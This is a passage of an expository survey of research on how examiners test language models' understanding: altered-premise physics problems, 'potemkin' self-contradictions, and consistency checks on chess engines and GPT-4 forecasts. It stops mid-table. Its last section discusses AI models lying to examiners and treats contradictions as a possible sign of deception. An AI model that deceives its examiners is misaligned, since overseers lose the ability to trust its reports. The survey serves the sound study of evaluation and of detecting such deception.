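In physics, an examiner can sometimes prove whether changing a premise should change the answer, instead of relying on judgment. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar built 155 families of four physics problems for *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), with the same answer within each family. One family asks for the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 metres per second, and mentions that the laboratory floor has an area of 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. An algebra program proves that the floor area does not appear in the formula for the answer, so the answer should stay the same when this premise is altered.

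Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer, 36 joules, all four times, but the probability it assigned to that answer was 2.8 times lower for the largest floor than for the smallest. Across 140 families, the irrelevant detail cut the probability of the right answer by a factor of at least 1.65 in 50% of cases for Qwen and 23% for Llama-3.1-8B. The effect was largest when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In one problem whose answer was 6.928 newton-metres, mentioning an unrelated torque of 6.9 cut the probability by a factor of more than 20,000. Both models are small and old. A shift in probability is not a violation if the answer stays the same, but a model that simply applied the formula would show no shift.

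Mishra and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the model, so random sampling cannot explain their result. An examiner who sees only text can check for the effect of sampling by asking the same question several times in the same words. Raj and colleagues did this at different temperatures. The answers of text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, scored 82 out of 100 for agreement when the wording stayed the same and 54 when it changed, so rewording caused most of the inconsistency. Llama 2-13B contradicted itself almost as much with the same wording, scoring 24, as with new wordings, scoring 21. An examiner who had tried only paraphrases would have blamed the wording.

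*How You Ask Matters!* (2026) also separates the effect of rewording from random variation, in systems that decide when to look up documents before answering. Over three complete runs with Llama-3.1-8B and QwQ-32B, accuracy varied much less between runs than it fell when people reworded the questions. Yu and colleagues controlled for randomness most directly, by switching off random sampling in the models they tested.

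### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

The best-known early experiment with altered premises is *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which took 11 tasks that models did well and changed the rules. For instance, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9. Base 9 has no digit 9, so 7 + 2 gives 0 and carries 1, and 2 + 6 + 1 does the same. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, and chess with the knights and bishops swapped.

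GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 consistently did worse under the changed rules, and in arithmetic the accuracy of some fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. To check that the models had understood the new rule, Wu and colleagues also asked much simpler questions, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly but still did worse on the main task. On most tasks, however, the models did better than chance, and models that did better under the normal rules usually also did better under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues therefore see reasoning and recitation as matters of degree.

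Wu and colleagues accept that some of the changed tasks may be harder than the originals. Base 11 has an extra digit, and a musician asked for a note of a melody in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then convert it. But difficulty does not easily explain why the models added better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Familiarity is the more likely cause, because bases 8 and 16 are common in computing.

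Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested the objection more directly in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*. They built logic problems with the same form and number of steps, but with conclusions that either fit known facts or contradicted them, as "all cats are Siamese" does. They instructed the models to reason only from the premises. Across these problems and five older collections, 11 models averaged 72% when the material fit known facts and 58% when it did not.

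The older collections don't match the problems as carefully, so some of that gap may reflect differences in difficulty. In the matched problems, the gap was only about 6 percentage points for the shortest chains of "if... then" statements. It did not grow much as the chains got longer, although growth would be expected if the models were losing track of hard problems. For some forms that involve negation, such as "A or B; not A; therefore B", the gap was over 30 points. Asking the models beforehand whether the conclusion was believable cut the average gap from 14 points to 7. The question added no information about the logic, so the models must have been able to do some of the reasoning they had got wrong. A model that fails when a premise is altered may therefore still be able to use the theory, because what it remembers may have interfered.

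### Current models and altered physics

The leading models now make few real mistakes on standard physics tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) rechecked the errors recorded on such tests. For the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, it attributed 86 of 98 errors to the benchmark, 4 to the grading and only 8 to the models. It also examined 45 questions, drawn from several benchmarks, that GPT-5.6-Sol got right at most once in four attempts.

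Some of the remaining failures resemble the gas example, in that the model relied on a correct result without checking whether its conditions held. In one question, a projectile explodes in flight, and all four attempts applied an argument about the fragments' centre of mass to their landing points. The centre of mass continues along the original path only while every fragment is in the air, because the ground pushes on any fragment that hits it. In another question, all four attempts accepted that a system was superconducting and overlooked a special case that the question explicitly allowed, in which particles cannot hop from site to site.

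Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, gave 10 or 12 everyday observations from an imaginary world with different physical laws to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to infer the laws, restate them precisely and use them to predict new cases, with a fresh session for each stage. Each model made five attempts per world. Six of the 15 attempts passed every stage in a world where force determines speed instead of acceleration, and six of 15 did in a world that follows Aristotle's physics. None did in "Decay World", where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second.

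The grading was strict. In the force-and-speed world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five attempts but failed three because its list of rules was repetitive or badly organised. The models also had to discover the law, whereas an ordinary altered-premise check states the change. The score of zero in Decay World therefore doesn't measure how well they apply a change they have been told about.

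The individual predictions are more useful. In Decay World, a spring that swings 10 cm at the start swings only 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. All 60 numerical predictions about new cases had the right direction, but 23 had the wrong size. The model's most common mistake was to assume that energy was the quantity that decays and work out everything else from it, as one might in ordinary physics. For the spring, whose energy depends on the square of the swing, this would give about 6 cm.

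An examiner who knew only the direction of the change would have passed all 60 predictions. On research questions, examiners often know only the direction. For the torn star, an astronomer can say which way the light should shift but may need a simulation to say how far. Zhang's result suggests that an examiner can now learn little about leading models by checking direction alone, because the test is too easy for them.

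### Double counterfactual consistency

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, proposed a way to alter premises without knowing how the answer should change. In their method, double counterfactual consistency, the model changes a question and then changes it back. One of their examples goes as follows.

1. The model answers the original question. A shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analogue and the rest are OLED. How many are OLED? The model answers 25.
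2. The model invents a change and answers the new question. If the shop sells five more smart TVs and the total stays at 40, the answer is 20.
3. The model reverses its change and answers once more. It gets 25 again.

The model passes if its answers in steps 1 and 3 match. Lin and colleagues tested six fairly small open models, two each from the Llama, Phi and Qwen families. They compared how often each model passed (its consistency) with its accuracy, and counted an answer as correct only if the model gave it twice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most models were more accurate than consistent, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. On CruxEval, which asks about the inputs and outputs of short programs, consistency was generally higher than accuracy. Both were low on the competition problems in MATH.

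They also used the check as a filter, making a model start again until its first and last answers agreed. This took 3.97 attempts on average. The filter raised accuracy on school problems with an added condition. On altered programming problems, it helped the Llama models but made some others worse.

A failure of this check can be hard to interpret because the model also writes the questions. In one problem, a child has 62 toys, 48 of which are not bouncy balls, and Phi-4 found that 14 are. It then raised the total to 70 and got 22. To undo the change, it restored the total to 62 but added that someone had counted two stuffed animals too many, and got 16. All three answers were correct for the questions as written, and the model failed the check because its last question did not restore the original problem.

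A deeper problem with a pass is that nobody checks the middle answer. The last answer need not depend on it, although Lin and colleagues argue that it does. In one of their examples, a Llama model that they had deliberately overtrained on this check claimed that 55 is at least 63 and wrongly answered 55. It then said that the changed question had no answer, returned to 55 and passed.

They suggest running the three steps in separate conversations so that the model cannot copy its original answer. This would still not detect a model that always answers "doubles". Asked about the rigid container, then the piston, then the rigid container again, such a model answers "doubles" three times and passes. To detect the error, the examiner has to know that the pressure under the piston stays the same.

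## Defining a concept without being able to use it

An examiner can also compare a model's definition of a concept with the way the model uses it. In the opening example of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o correctly explains that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. When asked to write in that scheme, it supplies a word that doesn't rhyme. When asked whether the result rhymes, it says no. Mancoridis and colleagues call such failures potemkins, after the Potemkin villages, façades that looked like real settlements. They think no person would give this combination of answers, and they use the example to argue against testing models with exams written for people.

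### Why short exams work for people

A haiku is a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. A teacher can't ask students about every possible haiku, but a few questions are enough to test their understanding because students misunderstand haikus in only a few ways, and each misunderstanding produces consistent mistakes. For example, a student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

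Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise. An interpretation f of a concept assigns 1 to everything it counts as valid, such as a particular poem, and 0 to everything else. The correct interpretation is f\*, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which

f ∈ Fₕ and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S ⇒ f = f\*.

In other words, a person who answers every question in S correctly must have understood the concept.

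Suppose that people make only two mistakes about haikus. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others accept any poem with three lines. Then the question "Is this 5-8-5 poem a haiku?" is a keystone set by itself, because both groups would answer yes and only people who understand haikus would answer no. A model that applies the right pattern but rejects any poem containing a question mark would also answer no, so it would pass this one-question exam even though it has misunderstood the concept. Each haiku it rejects because of a question mark is a potemkin.

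Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that keystone sets are valid tests for models if models and people have the same possible interpretations. The tests also work under a slightly weaker condition, that models make some of the mistakes people make and no others. If neither condition holds, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of test questions should still get about 95% on another sample of the same kind, but the score doesn't show how the model will do on other tasks.

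### From definitions to examples

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, such as slant rhyme. Nine came from game theory, such as Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Eleven were psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They used a correct definition as the keystone, and 94.2% of the models' definitions were correct.

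For each concept a model had correctly defined, it then had to classify examples as fitting the concept or not, generate new examples under certain constraints, and edit examples so that they would fit or stop fitting. The failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong classifications so that a rate of 1 would match chance. The 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of the classifications were wrong, while the 0.40 for generating and editing means that 40% of the answers were wrong.

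The rates differ a good deal by field. The figures for each field below are simple averages of the seven models' published rates.

| Field | Classifying (1 = chance) | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Game theory | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Psychological biases | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Overall, as published | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Some of these failures have explanations other than a missing concept. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but those tasks were demanding. For Pareto optimality, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, a model had to fill in a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any number. A model that repeats a number has failed to follow an instruction, but it may still understand Pareto optimality.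 In psychology, the models had to decide whether the writers of Reddit posts showed biases such as overestimating how much other people notice them. The majority view of three psychologists counted as the correct answer, so some of the models' errors may be differences of opinion.

Defining a concept may also be too easy a test of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore tried longer exams, in which a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly. They then tested it on ten more classification questions. Lengthening the exam improved the results only modestly.

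The figures also imply that an examiner can learn only a limited amount from a correct definition. Suppose a model understands 70 out of 100 concepts and gives six wrong definitions. Even if all six are for concepts it doesn't understand, it still defines 24 of the other 30 correctly. It then understands 70 of the 94 concepts it defines correctly, so a correct definition raises the probability that it understands a concept from 70% to only 74%.

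### Models that judge their own work

Checking examples by hand takes experts, so Mancoridis and colleagues also built two automatic consistency checks in which a model judges its own output.

In one test, nine models each wrote five examples and five non-examples of every concept. In a separate query, the same model judged whether each one was an example. The score is twice the share of judgments that contradicted what the model had set out to write, so 0 means perfect agreement and 1 means chance. The average was 0.22, or a disagreement in 11% of cases. The test was meant to distinguish contradictory misunderstandings from consistent ones. A model that consistently treated 5-8-5 as the syllable pattern of a haiku would write an incorrect haiku, judge it correct and pass.

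The grading test starts with questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. When a model answers one correctly, it writes five new questions about the same concept, answers them, and writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. It then grades the answers in new queries, where it should accept the originals and reject the altered ones. In one case, Claude correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they are third cousins, but marked this answer wrong when grading it.

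The average score on the grading test was 0.62, which means the models' verdicts differed from the expected ones 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the rate of potemkins. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer was wrong or the model was wrong to reject it, and they count both as misunderstanding. If it accepts its own wrong answer, the test counts neither mistake.

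There is good evidence that models overlook many of their own mistakes. In the experiment with imaginary physical worlds described in the previous section, Zhang also had each model review its own work. In 22 of the 30 attempts that contained an error in the physics, the model reported none.

But the argument gives a lower bound on errors, and not every error shows misunderstanding. A model may understand what a cousin is but miscount the generations once, and this would count as a potemkin. So would writing an ambiguous question, or failing to put a real error into the altered answer and then correctly accepting it.

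The two tests also rank the models very differently.

| Model | Example test | Grading test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 0.66 |

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, asks why models trained to reason step by step, such as o3-mini, rarely contradicted themselves on the example test but did no better than other models on the grading test. The most likely reason is that the grading test is harder. In the example test, o3-mini could choose a textbook example of a slant rhyme or an obvious non-example. In the grading test, it had to check whole answers on a wide range of exam subjects, and the errors in the altered answers were meant to be subtle. If it accepted all its original answers but missed two-thirds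 of the planted errors, it would score about 0.66. That would show a real weakness at finding errors, but it could still have a coherent grasp of most of the concepts.

### Whether models misunderstand as people do

The LessWrong post's main objection is that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition does not prove understanding even in people. Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who can define these concepts fail to use them. They give selected examples of mistakes that people would typically not make, but these cannot show how much models and people differ. The post's writer also objects to the doubled scores and halves them all. Halving gives the right error rate for classifying but not for generating or editing, since Mancoridis and colleagues had not doubled those scores.

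Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested the premise about human and machine mistakes more directly. They gave 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each answered by at least 50 students, to Llama and Qwen models of various sizes. When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 49% to 59% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong answers. However, the probabilities that models assigned to the wrong answers correlated only moderately with how often students chose them, at 0.28 to 0.37 for the larger models.

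So the mistakes overlap but aren't the same. The multiple-choice format probably exaggerates the overlap, since good wrong options reflect common student mistakes, and a model whose misunderstanding no person shares must still pick one of those options. Liu and colleagues also point out that students' misconceptions can persist despite teaching, and that physics teachers have a test for them, the Force Concept Inventory. This supports the LessWrong objection, because teachers would hardly need such a test if ordinary exams reliably exposed misunderstanding.

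Later models still contradict themselves. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) extended the self-judging tests to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own examples and 0.67 when they judged their own non-examples. Converted to the 2025 scale, these results average 0.22, the same as in the earlier tests. Because the concepts are different, this doesn't show that models have failed to improve.

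In another of their tests, a model must rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, and then answer it. GPT-5 scored 0.79 and the newer GPT-5.2 only 0.13, a large difference even with standard errors of about 0.15. The difference may reflect how the models write such questions as much as how well they understand the concepts.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared models' self-agreement with their physician-confirmed mistakes on medical cases. Models with higher self-agreement repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for ordinary benchmark scores. The comparison covered only ten models, so a few unusual ones could affect this correlation. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a good score on the example test as evidence of understanding.

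### The same gap in physics

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) tests 52 concepts from school physics, such as gravity, buoyancy and the reflection of light, which are closer to scientific explanation than literary techniques and psychological biases are. It also includes the human comparison that Mancoridis and colleagues lacked. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 identified at least 95% of the concepts from Wikipedia definitions with the names removed. Human raters found no factual errors in the two models' own descriptions of the concepts.

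The researchers then drew the concepts as pairs of coloured grids. In a simple drawing of gravity, an apple hangs from a tree in one grid and lies on the ground in the other. Each test-taker saw three pairs and chose among four concepts, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. On the main test set, people were right 90% of the time. GPT-4o scored 45% when it saw the grids as images, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 scored 43%.

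Reading the grids was not the models' main difficulty. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to describe the objects in 60 pairs and say what had changed, it was right 87% of the time. Showing GPT-4 worked examples for other concepts didn't help, and neither did training two smaller models on other grid puzzles. But recognising that a few moving squares stand for gravity also requires skill at visual analogy. Someone could be poor at that and still predict correctly how far a stone falls, which is closer to what a physicist means by understanding gravity. These models are also old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

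Zhang's experiment comes closer to scientific use, because the models had to predict new cases from laws they had stated themselves. The counts below split the published results by whether the stated law was correct, out of 15 attempts in each world.

| World | Correct statement of the laws | All predictions right | Faulty statement of the laws | All predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force determines speed | 9 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
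| Aristotle's physics | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Decay World | 3 | 0 | 12 | 1 |

In the force-and-speed world, every model that stated the law correctly could also use it, and none of the 45 numerical predictions reverted to the sizes Newton's law would give. In Decay World, where every measurable quantity steadily shrinks, all three attempts that stated the law correctly made at least one wrong prediction. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a model can state a law correctly and still misapply it when the law covers several areas of physics where the model knows other formulas.

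A model can also use a concept that it defines poorly. In the force-and-speed world, five of the six attempts with a faulty statement of the laws still led to correct predictions. Claude made two of the faulty statements, dropping or distorting a rule when it restated its laws precisely. Gemini made the other four, bringing back the ordinary law, in which force determines acceleration. People, too, can often use a concept that they can't define. An examiner should therefore be slow to conclude from a poor definition that a model lacks understanding.

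### Slips and misunderstandings

People who understand long multiplication still make mistakes when they do it, and nobody concludes that they don't know what multiplication is. The theory of keystone sets doesn't allow for such slips, because it counts an interpretation as correct only if it classifies every possible example correctly. If people who understand haikus can still misjudge any given poem through inattention, then no short exam is a keystone set even for people, because someone could pass it and still misjudge a poem outside it.

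Under the theory, slips could count as noise and only lasting errors as misunderstandings. Telling the two apart would then take more than a single wrong answer. Slips also make strict exams misleading. A model that understood a concept but slipped on 5% of questions would have about a 40% chance of making at least one mistake in ten questions (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

An examiner can help separate slips from misunderstanding by asking for several uses of the concept in new conversations and checking whether the errors form a pattern. Scattered errors suggest slips, while a model that gives the middle line eight syllables every time has probably learned the wrong rule. The examiner can also ask the model to check its work. In the rhyme example, GPT-4o recognized that its own line didn't rhyme, so it evidently had some knowledge of rhyme that it failed to use while writing. Mancoridis and colleagues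 see such contradictions as a sign of an incoherent concept, but they could equally mean that the model had the concept and failed to apply it.

*Comprehension Without Competence* favours the latter view. It argues that models often state correct principles but don't reliably apply them, because they fail to carry out the computation, not because they lack access to the knowledge. If so, a definition is good evidence of what a model knows but poor evidence of what it can do. However, the working definition of scientific understanding includes applying a theory to new cases, so a model that regularly fails to do this lacks part of that understanding, whatever the cause.

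Whether people make the same mistakes matters less to someone who has to rely on the answers. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* discusses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With eight discs, the shortest solution takes 255 moves, and many people make a mistake somewhere. The article concedes this but replies that people invented computers to do long, tedious tasks reliably. This is a good reason to demand low error rates from models, but it doesn't show that a model that makes a mistake on move 180 has failed to understand the puzzle, any more than it would for a person.

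### Questioning human authors

Computer scientists now have a similar problem with people. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in its field, requires a video with every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the programme committee says it requires the video because AI tools have made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Someone who wrote a paper this way would probably struggle to explain the result or answer basic questions about it at the conference.

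STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require at least one author to appear on screen and spend 20 to 30 minutes explaining the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main difficulties. AI may help with making the slides and organising the talk, but a human author must give it. Reviewers still mainly judge the written paper, according to STOC's *Call for Papers*. They don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

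The rule relies on Mancoridis and colleagues' assumption that a person who can explain an idea well has understood it. A half-hour talk about a new proof is a much better test than a one-line definition, because the speaker has far more to memorise and more chances to go wrong. Such a talk would be weak evidence that a model understood the proof, since models are best at fluent explanation. It is imperfect evidence about people too, because an author could rehearse a script that an AI had written, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why the proof needs a certain assumption.

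The audience can ask such questions at the conference in June 2027, but the committee announces its decisions in February. The committee calls the new policies experiments and says it chose ones it could administer on a large scale. It expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and STOC lists 1,665. Live questioning might still be possible. If one member of the 99-person committee interviewed each paper's authors for half an hour, each member would spend a little over eight hours on interviews.

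## Judging superhuman models by consistency alone

A committee that interviews mathematicians about their proof can usually follow the answers. If a model's ability far exceeded any person's, its questioners might not be able to follow its answers at all. Fluri and colleagues designed their consistency checks for this situation.

Their argument is that comparing two answers can expose a mistake even when nobody can grade either answer alone. A casual chess player may have no idea who is winning a complicated position without pawns, but knows that turning the board around doesn't change who is winning. If a program gives White a 70% chance of winning on one board and 5% on the same board turned around, at least one of the figures is badly wrong. This check takes no more knowledge for a superhuman program than for a beginner. Comparing a program with human experts becomes misleading as the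 program improves, because the program loses marks wherever it is right and the experts are wrong. Counting its victories shows that it plays well, but not which of its judgments were mistakes.

### Testing software without a known answer

Software engineers had the same problem decades earlier. If a program finds the shortest route through a large road network, nobody can easily check the answer, because checking it means finding the shortest route. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed using each answer to design the next test. If the program reports that the shortest route from A to B is 34 kilometres, and every road runs both ways, then the shortest route from B to A must also be 34 kilometres. If the reported route passes through C, the shortest routes from A to C and from C to B must add up to 34.

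Chen and colleagues assume that a program has a bug even when its output looks right, and choose the next test to expose it. In one example, a program looks for the number 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 by repeatedly halving the part it still has to search. It correctly reports that 25 is in sixth place, but a coding error makes it skip an entry whenever it moves to the upper half. When a tester searches for 18 and 40, the numbers on either side of 25, the program reports that neither is in the list.

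Fluri and colleagues describe their checks as a form of metamorphic testing for questions whose answers are beyond human knowledge. They preferred rules without exceptions, so they didn't use tests such as flagging every position that a chess engine rates as losing for the side with an extra queen. This test would probably expose more mistakes, but some of the flagged evaluations would be correct, and a person who plays worse than the engine couldn't tell which.

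### Four checks on a chess engine

The main experiment tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), with 0 meaning a draw. It examined 400 possible continuations before each evaluation. The table gives the share of positions for which two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than 0.1 and by more than 0.5.

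| Change that should not affect the evaluation | Positions | Gap over 0.1 | Gap over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the positions of White and Black | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large gaps were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 boards is still about 180. The rates in the first row are higher partly because Fluri and colleagues compared each board with seven transformed versions and recorded the largest gap. They also generated these boards at random, because positions with many pieces and no pawns seldom occur in real games.

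Rotating or mirroring a board changed the player's estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to 0% because White could now force checkmate.

More search made Leela more consistent, but only slowly. When it examined eight times as many continuations (3,200 instead of 400), violations of the recommended-move check became 3 to 6.6 times rarer, depending on the size of the gap.

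Fluri and colleagues also looked for violations with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the boards with the largest gaps, combines and alters them, and repeats. With Leela examining 1,600 continuations, gaps over 0.75 appeared in 0.09% of the algorithm's boards, compared with 0.01% of random boards. The ninefold increase is imprecise because each search covered 50,000 boards, so only about five random boards had gaps that large. Two further runs gave 0.2% and 0.08%.

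Looking inside the model helps even more to find inconsistencies. Fluri and colleagues tested a small legal model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact of the case rarely changed the model's prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions.

### How much the chess violations prove

One chess player objected that nobody had shown Leela to be superhuman with so little search. The player's own copy found the winning move on both boards of a mirrored example after examining about 12,000 continuations, which took a few seconds on a home computer. After a private exchange with one of the researchers, the player withdrew the main objection and accepted that Leela is almost certainly superhuman with a few hundred continuations. By a rough estimate, an older version has a rating of about 3,000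 with only 100 continuations, which is higher than any person has reached.

The other part of the objection is still partly right, because an error that disappears after a few seconds of extra search is less worrying than one that remains. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study of another engine, Stockfish, and concluded that such tests are "not yet an effective technique" for finding its faults. Stockfish violated the consistency rules when it searched only ten half-moves ahead, but it was much more consistent in deeper searches, and for each position the violations disappeared beyond a certain depth. A violation at a shallow depth still proves that one of the evaluations is wrong, but the cause may be a search that stopped early rather than a bug.

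Engines that play equally well can also differ in consistency. Fluri and colleagues adjusted two versions of Stockfish, one that evaluates positions with a neural network and one that uses hand-written rules, until each played about as well as Leela. On the recommended-move check, the neural-network version had gaps over 0.25 in 5.1% of positions, compared with only 1.6% for the rule-based version. The rule-based version needed about 50 times as much search to play equally well, which probably explains most of its advantage in consistency. With equal search, it had gaps that large in 4.4% of positions and was the weaker player.

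Language models break similar rules far more often. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 pawnless positions before and after a half-turn of the board. They counted a pair as consistent if the two scores were within 300 centipawns (three pawns' worth) of each other. No model was consistent on more than 10.6% of the pairs. Five of the six answered without extended reasoning, so these rates may not apply to the best current models.

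The reasons the models gave suggest that their main problem was misreading the line of text that described the board, rather than poor chess judgment. They declined to score 1,367 of the rotated positions, and in 1,324 of these cases they wrongly called the position illegal. The most common reason they gave was that one side had two kings, although each side always had exactly one. An examiner who saw only the violations might have blamed the models' understanding of chess instead of their reading of the board.

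The result also shows why an examiner should count refusals. GPT-5.1 had by far the largest average gap, but it gave ordinary scores to both boards in 366 pairs. DeepSeek's average seemed much better, but it came from only 32 pairs.

### GPT-4's forecasts and GPT-3.5's bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues found few superhuman models outside games in 2023, so they also tested language models on questions whose answers nobody knew yet or could agree on. In the forecasting experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered 380 questions in 1,220 variants. The probabilities of an event and its opposite had to add up to 1, and rewording a question could not change the forecast. Forecasts for different years had to follow any necessary trend, so the predicted world record for the men's 100 metres could not get slower. Finally, forecasts for two events A and B had to satisfy a form of Bayes' rule,

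P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A),

because both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen.

Fluri and colleagues scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Event and its opposite | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Trend over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

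Randomness explains only a small part of this inconsistency. GPT-3.5 had strong violations on about 6% of questions when each was repeated four times word for word, compared with 30.8% when the questions were reworded.

Fluri and colleagues took the last row as a sign that more complex checks could keep finding errors as models improve. That may be true, but the rows use different standards for a strong violation. For an event and its opposite, the sum of the two probabilities had to be off by more than 0.2. For Bayes' rule, the score was the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of just over 0.04 was enough.

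In the legal experiment, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether 1,560 real suspects should get bail, then made each suspect's record better or worse and asked again. Earlier studies had asked whether a suspect would reoffend, but it is conceivable, if unlikely, that a person with one more crime on record is less likely to do so. But a further crime can hardly be a reason to grant bail. GPT-3.5 broke this rule in 78 cases, or 5%. It switched between a plain yes and a plain no in only 10 of them, and the others involved an answer of "undecided".

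All these models are obsolete, but the lesson from the bail result still applies. Fluri and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was so rarely inconsistent because each case had only a few features, which made a simple rule easy to apply consistently. Such a rule can still be unjust, since a model that denied bail to everyone would pass every check.

### Improving one check at a time

If a model became more consistent on one check, an examiner would want to know whether its other answers had improved too. Fluri and colleagues told the models that they were testing consistency between a question and its opposite. The instructions were to write out the opposite question first, consider both, and make sure the two probabilities added up to 1. The researchers then repeated this check, along with the rewording and Bayes checks. The new instructions didn't mention those two, so they served as held-out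 checks, kinds of check that the models had not been trained or tuned on.

The table gives GPT-4's strong violations at two temperatures.

| GPT-4 | Event and its opposite (175 pairs) | Rewording (104 questions) | Bayes' rule (51 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0, original instructions | 10.9% | 12.5% | 58.8% |
| Temperature 0, new instructions | 2.9% | 17.3% | 68.6% |
| Temperature 0.5, original instructions | 8.6% | 14.4% | 74.5% |
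| Temperature 0.5, new instructions | 4.6% | 9.6% | 62.7% |

At temperature 0, strong violations of the targeted check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while the rates for the other two checks rose. Fluri and colleagues emphasise this result, calling it a small piece of evidence that improving consistency on one check doesn't necessarily improve it in general. The increases amounted to only five more rewording questions and five more Bayes sets. At temperature 0.5, all three rates fell.

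The experiment therefore shows that the targeted check stopped being a useful guide to the others, not that improving one check harms the rest. This loss of usefulness is unsurprising, since a model can make two probabilities add up to 1 without knowing anything more about the future.

A second set of instructions, to reduce each question to a standard wording before answering it, didn't work even on reworded questions, which they were meant to help with. GPT-4's rate of strong violations on those questions rose from 12.5% to 14.4%.

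### AI scientists and lies

The researchers later extended their proposal to AI scientists, meaning models that answer questions about the world and do little on their own initiative. They thought GPT-4's contradictions came from poor knowledge and reasoning, and almost certainly not from hidden aims. They expected contradictions to become rarer as models improve, and also to become a better sign that a model was lying. Fluri and colleagues make the related assumption that deceiving people is harder for a model than honestly reporting what it believes.

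The first part of this argument is simple probability. The figures below are illustrative. Suppose a model lies on 1% of the topics an examiner raises.

| | Honest answers that break a check | Lies that break a check | Chance that a violation comes from a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20% | 30% | 1.5% |
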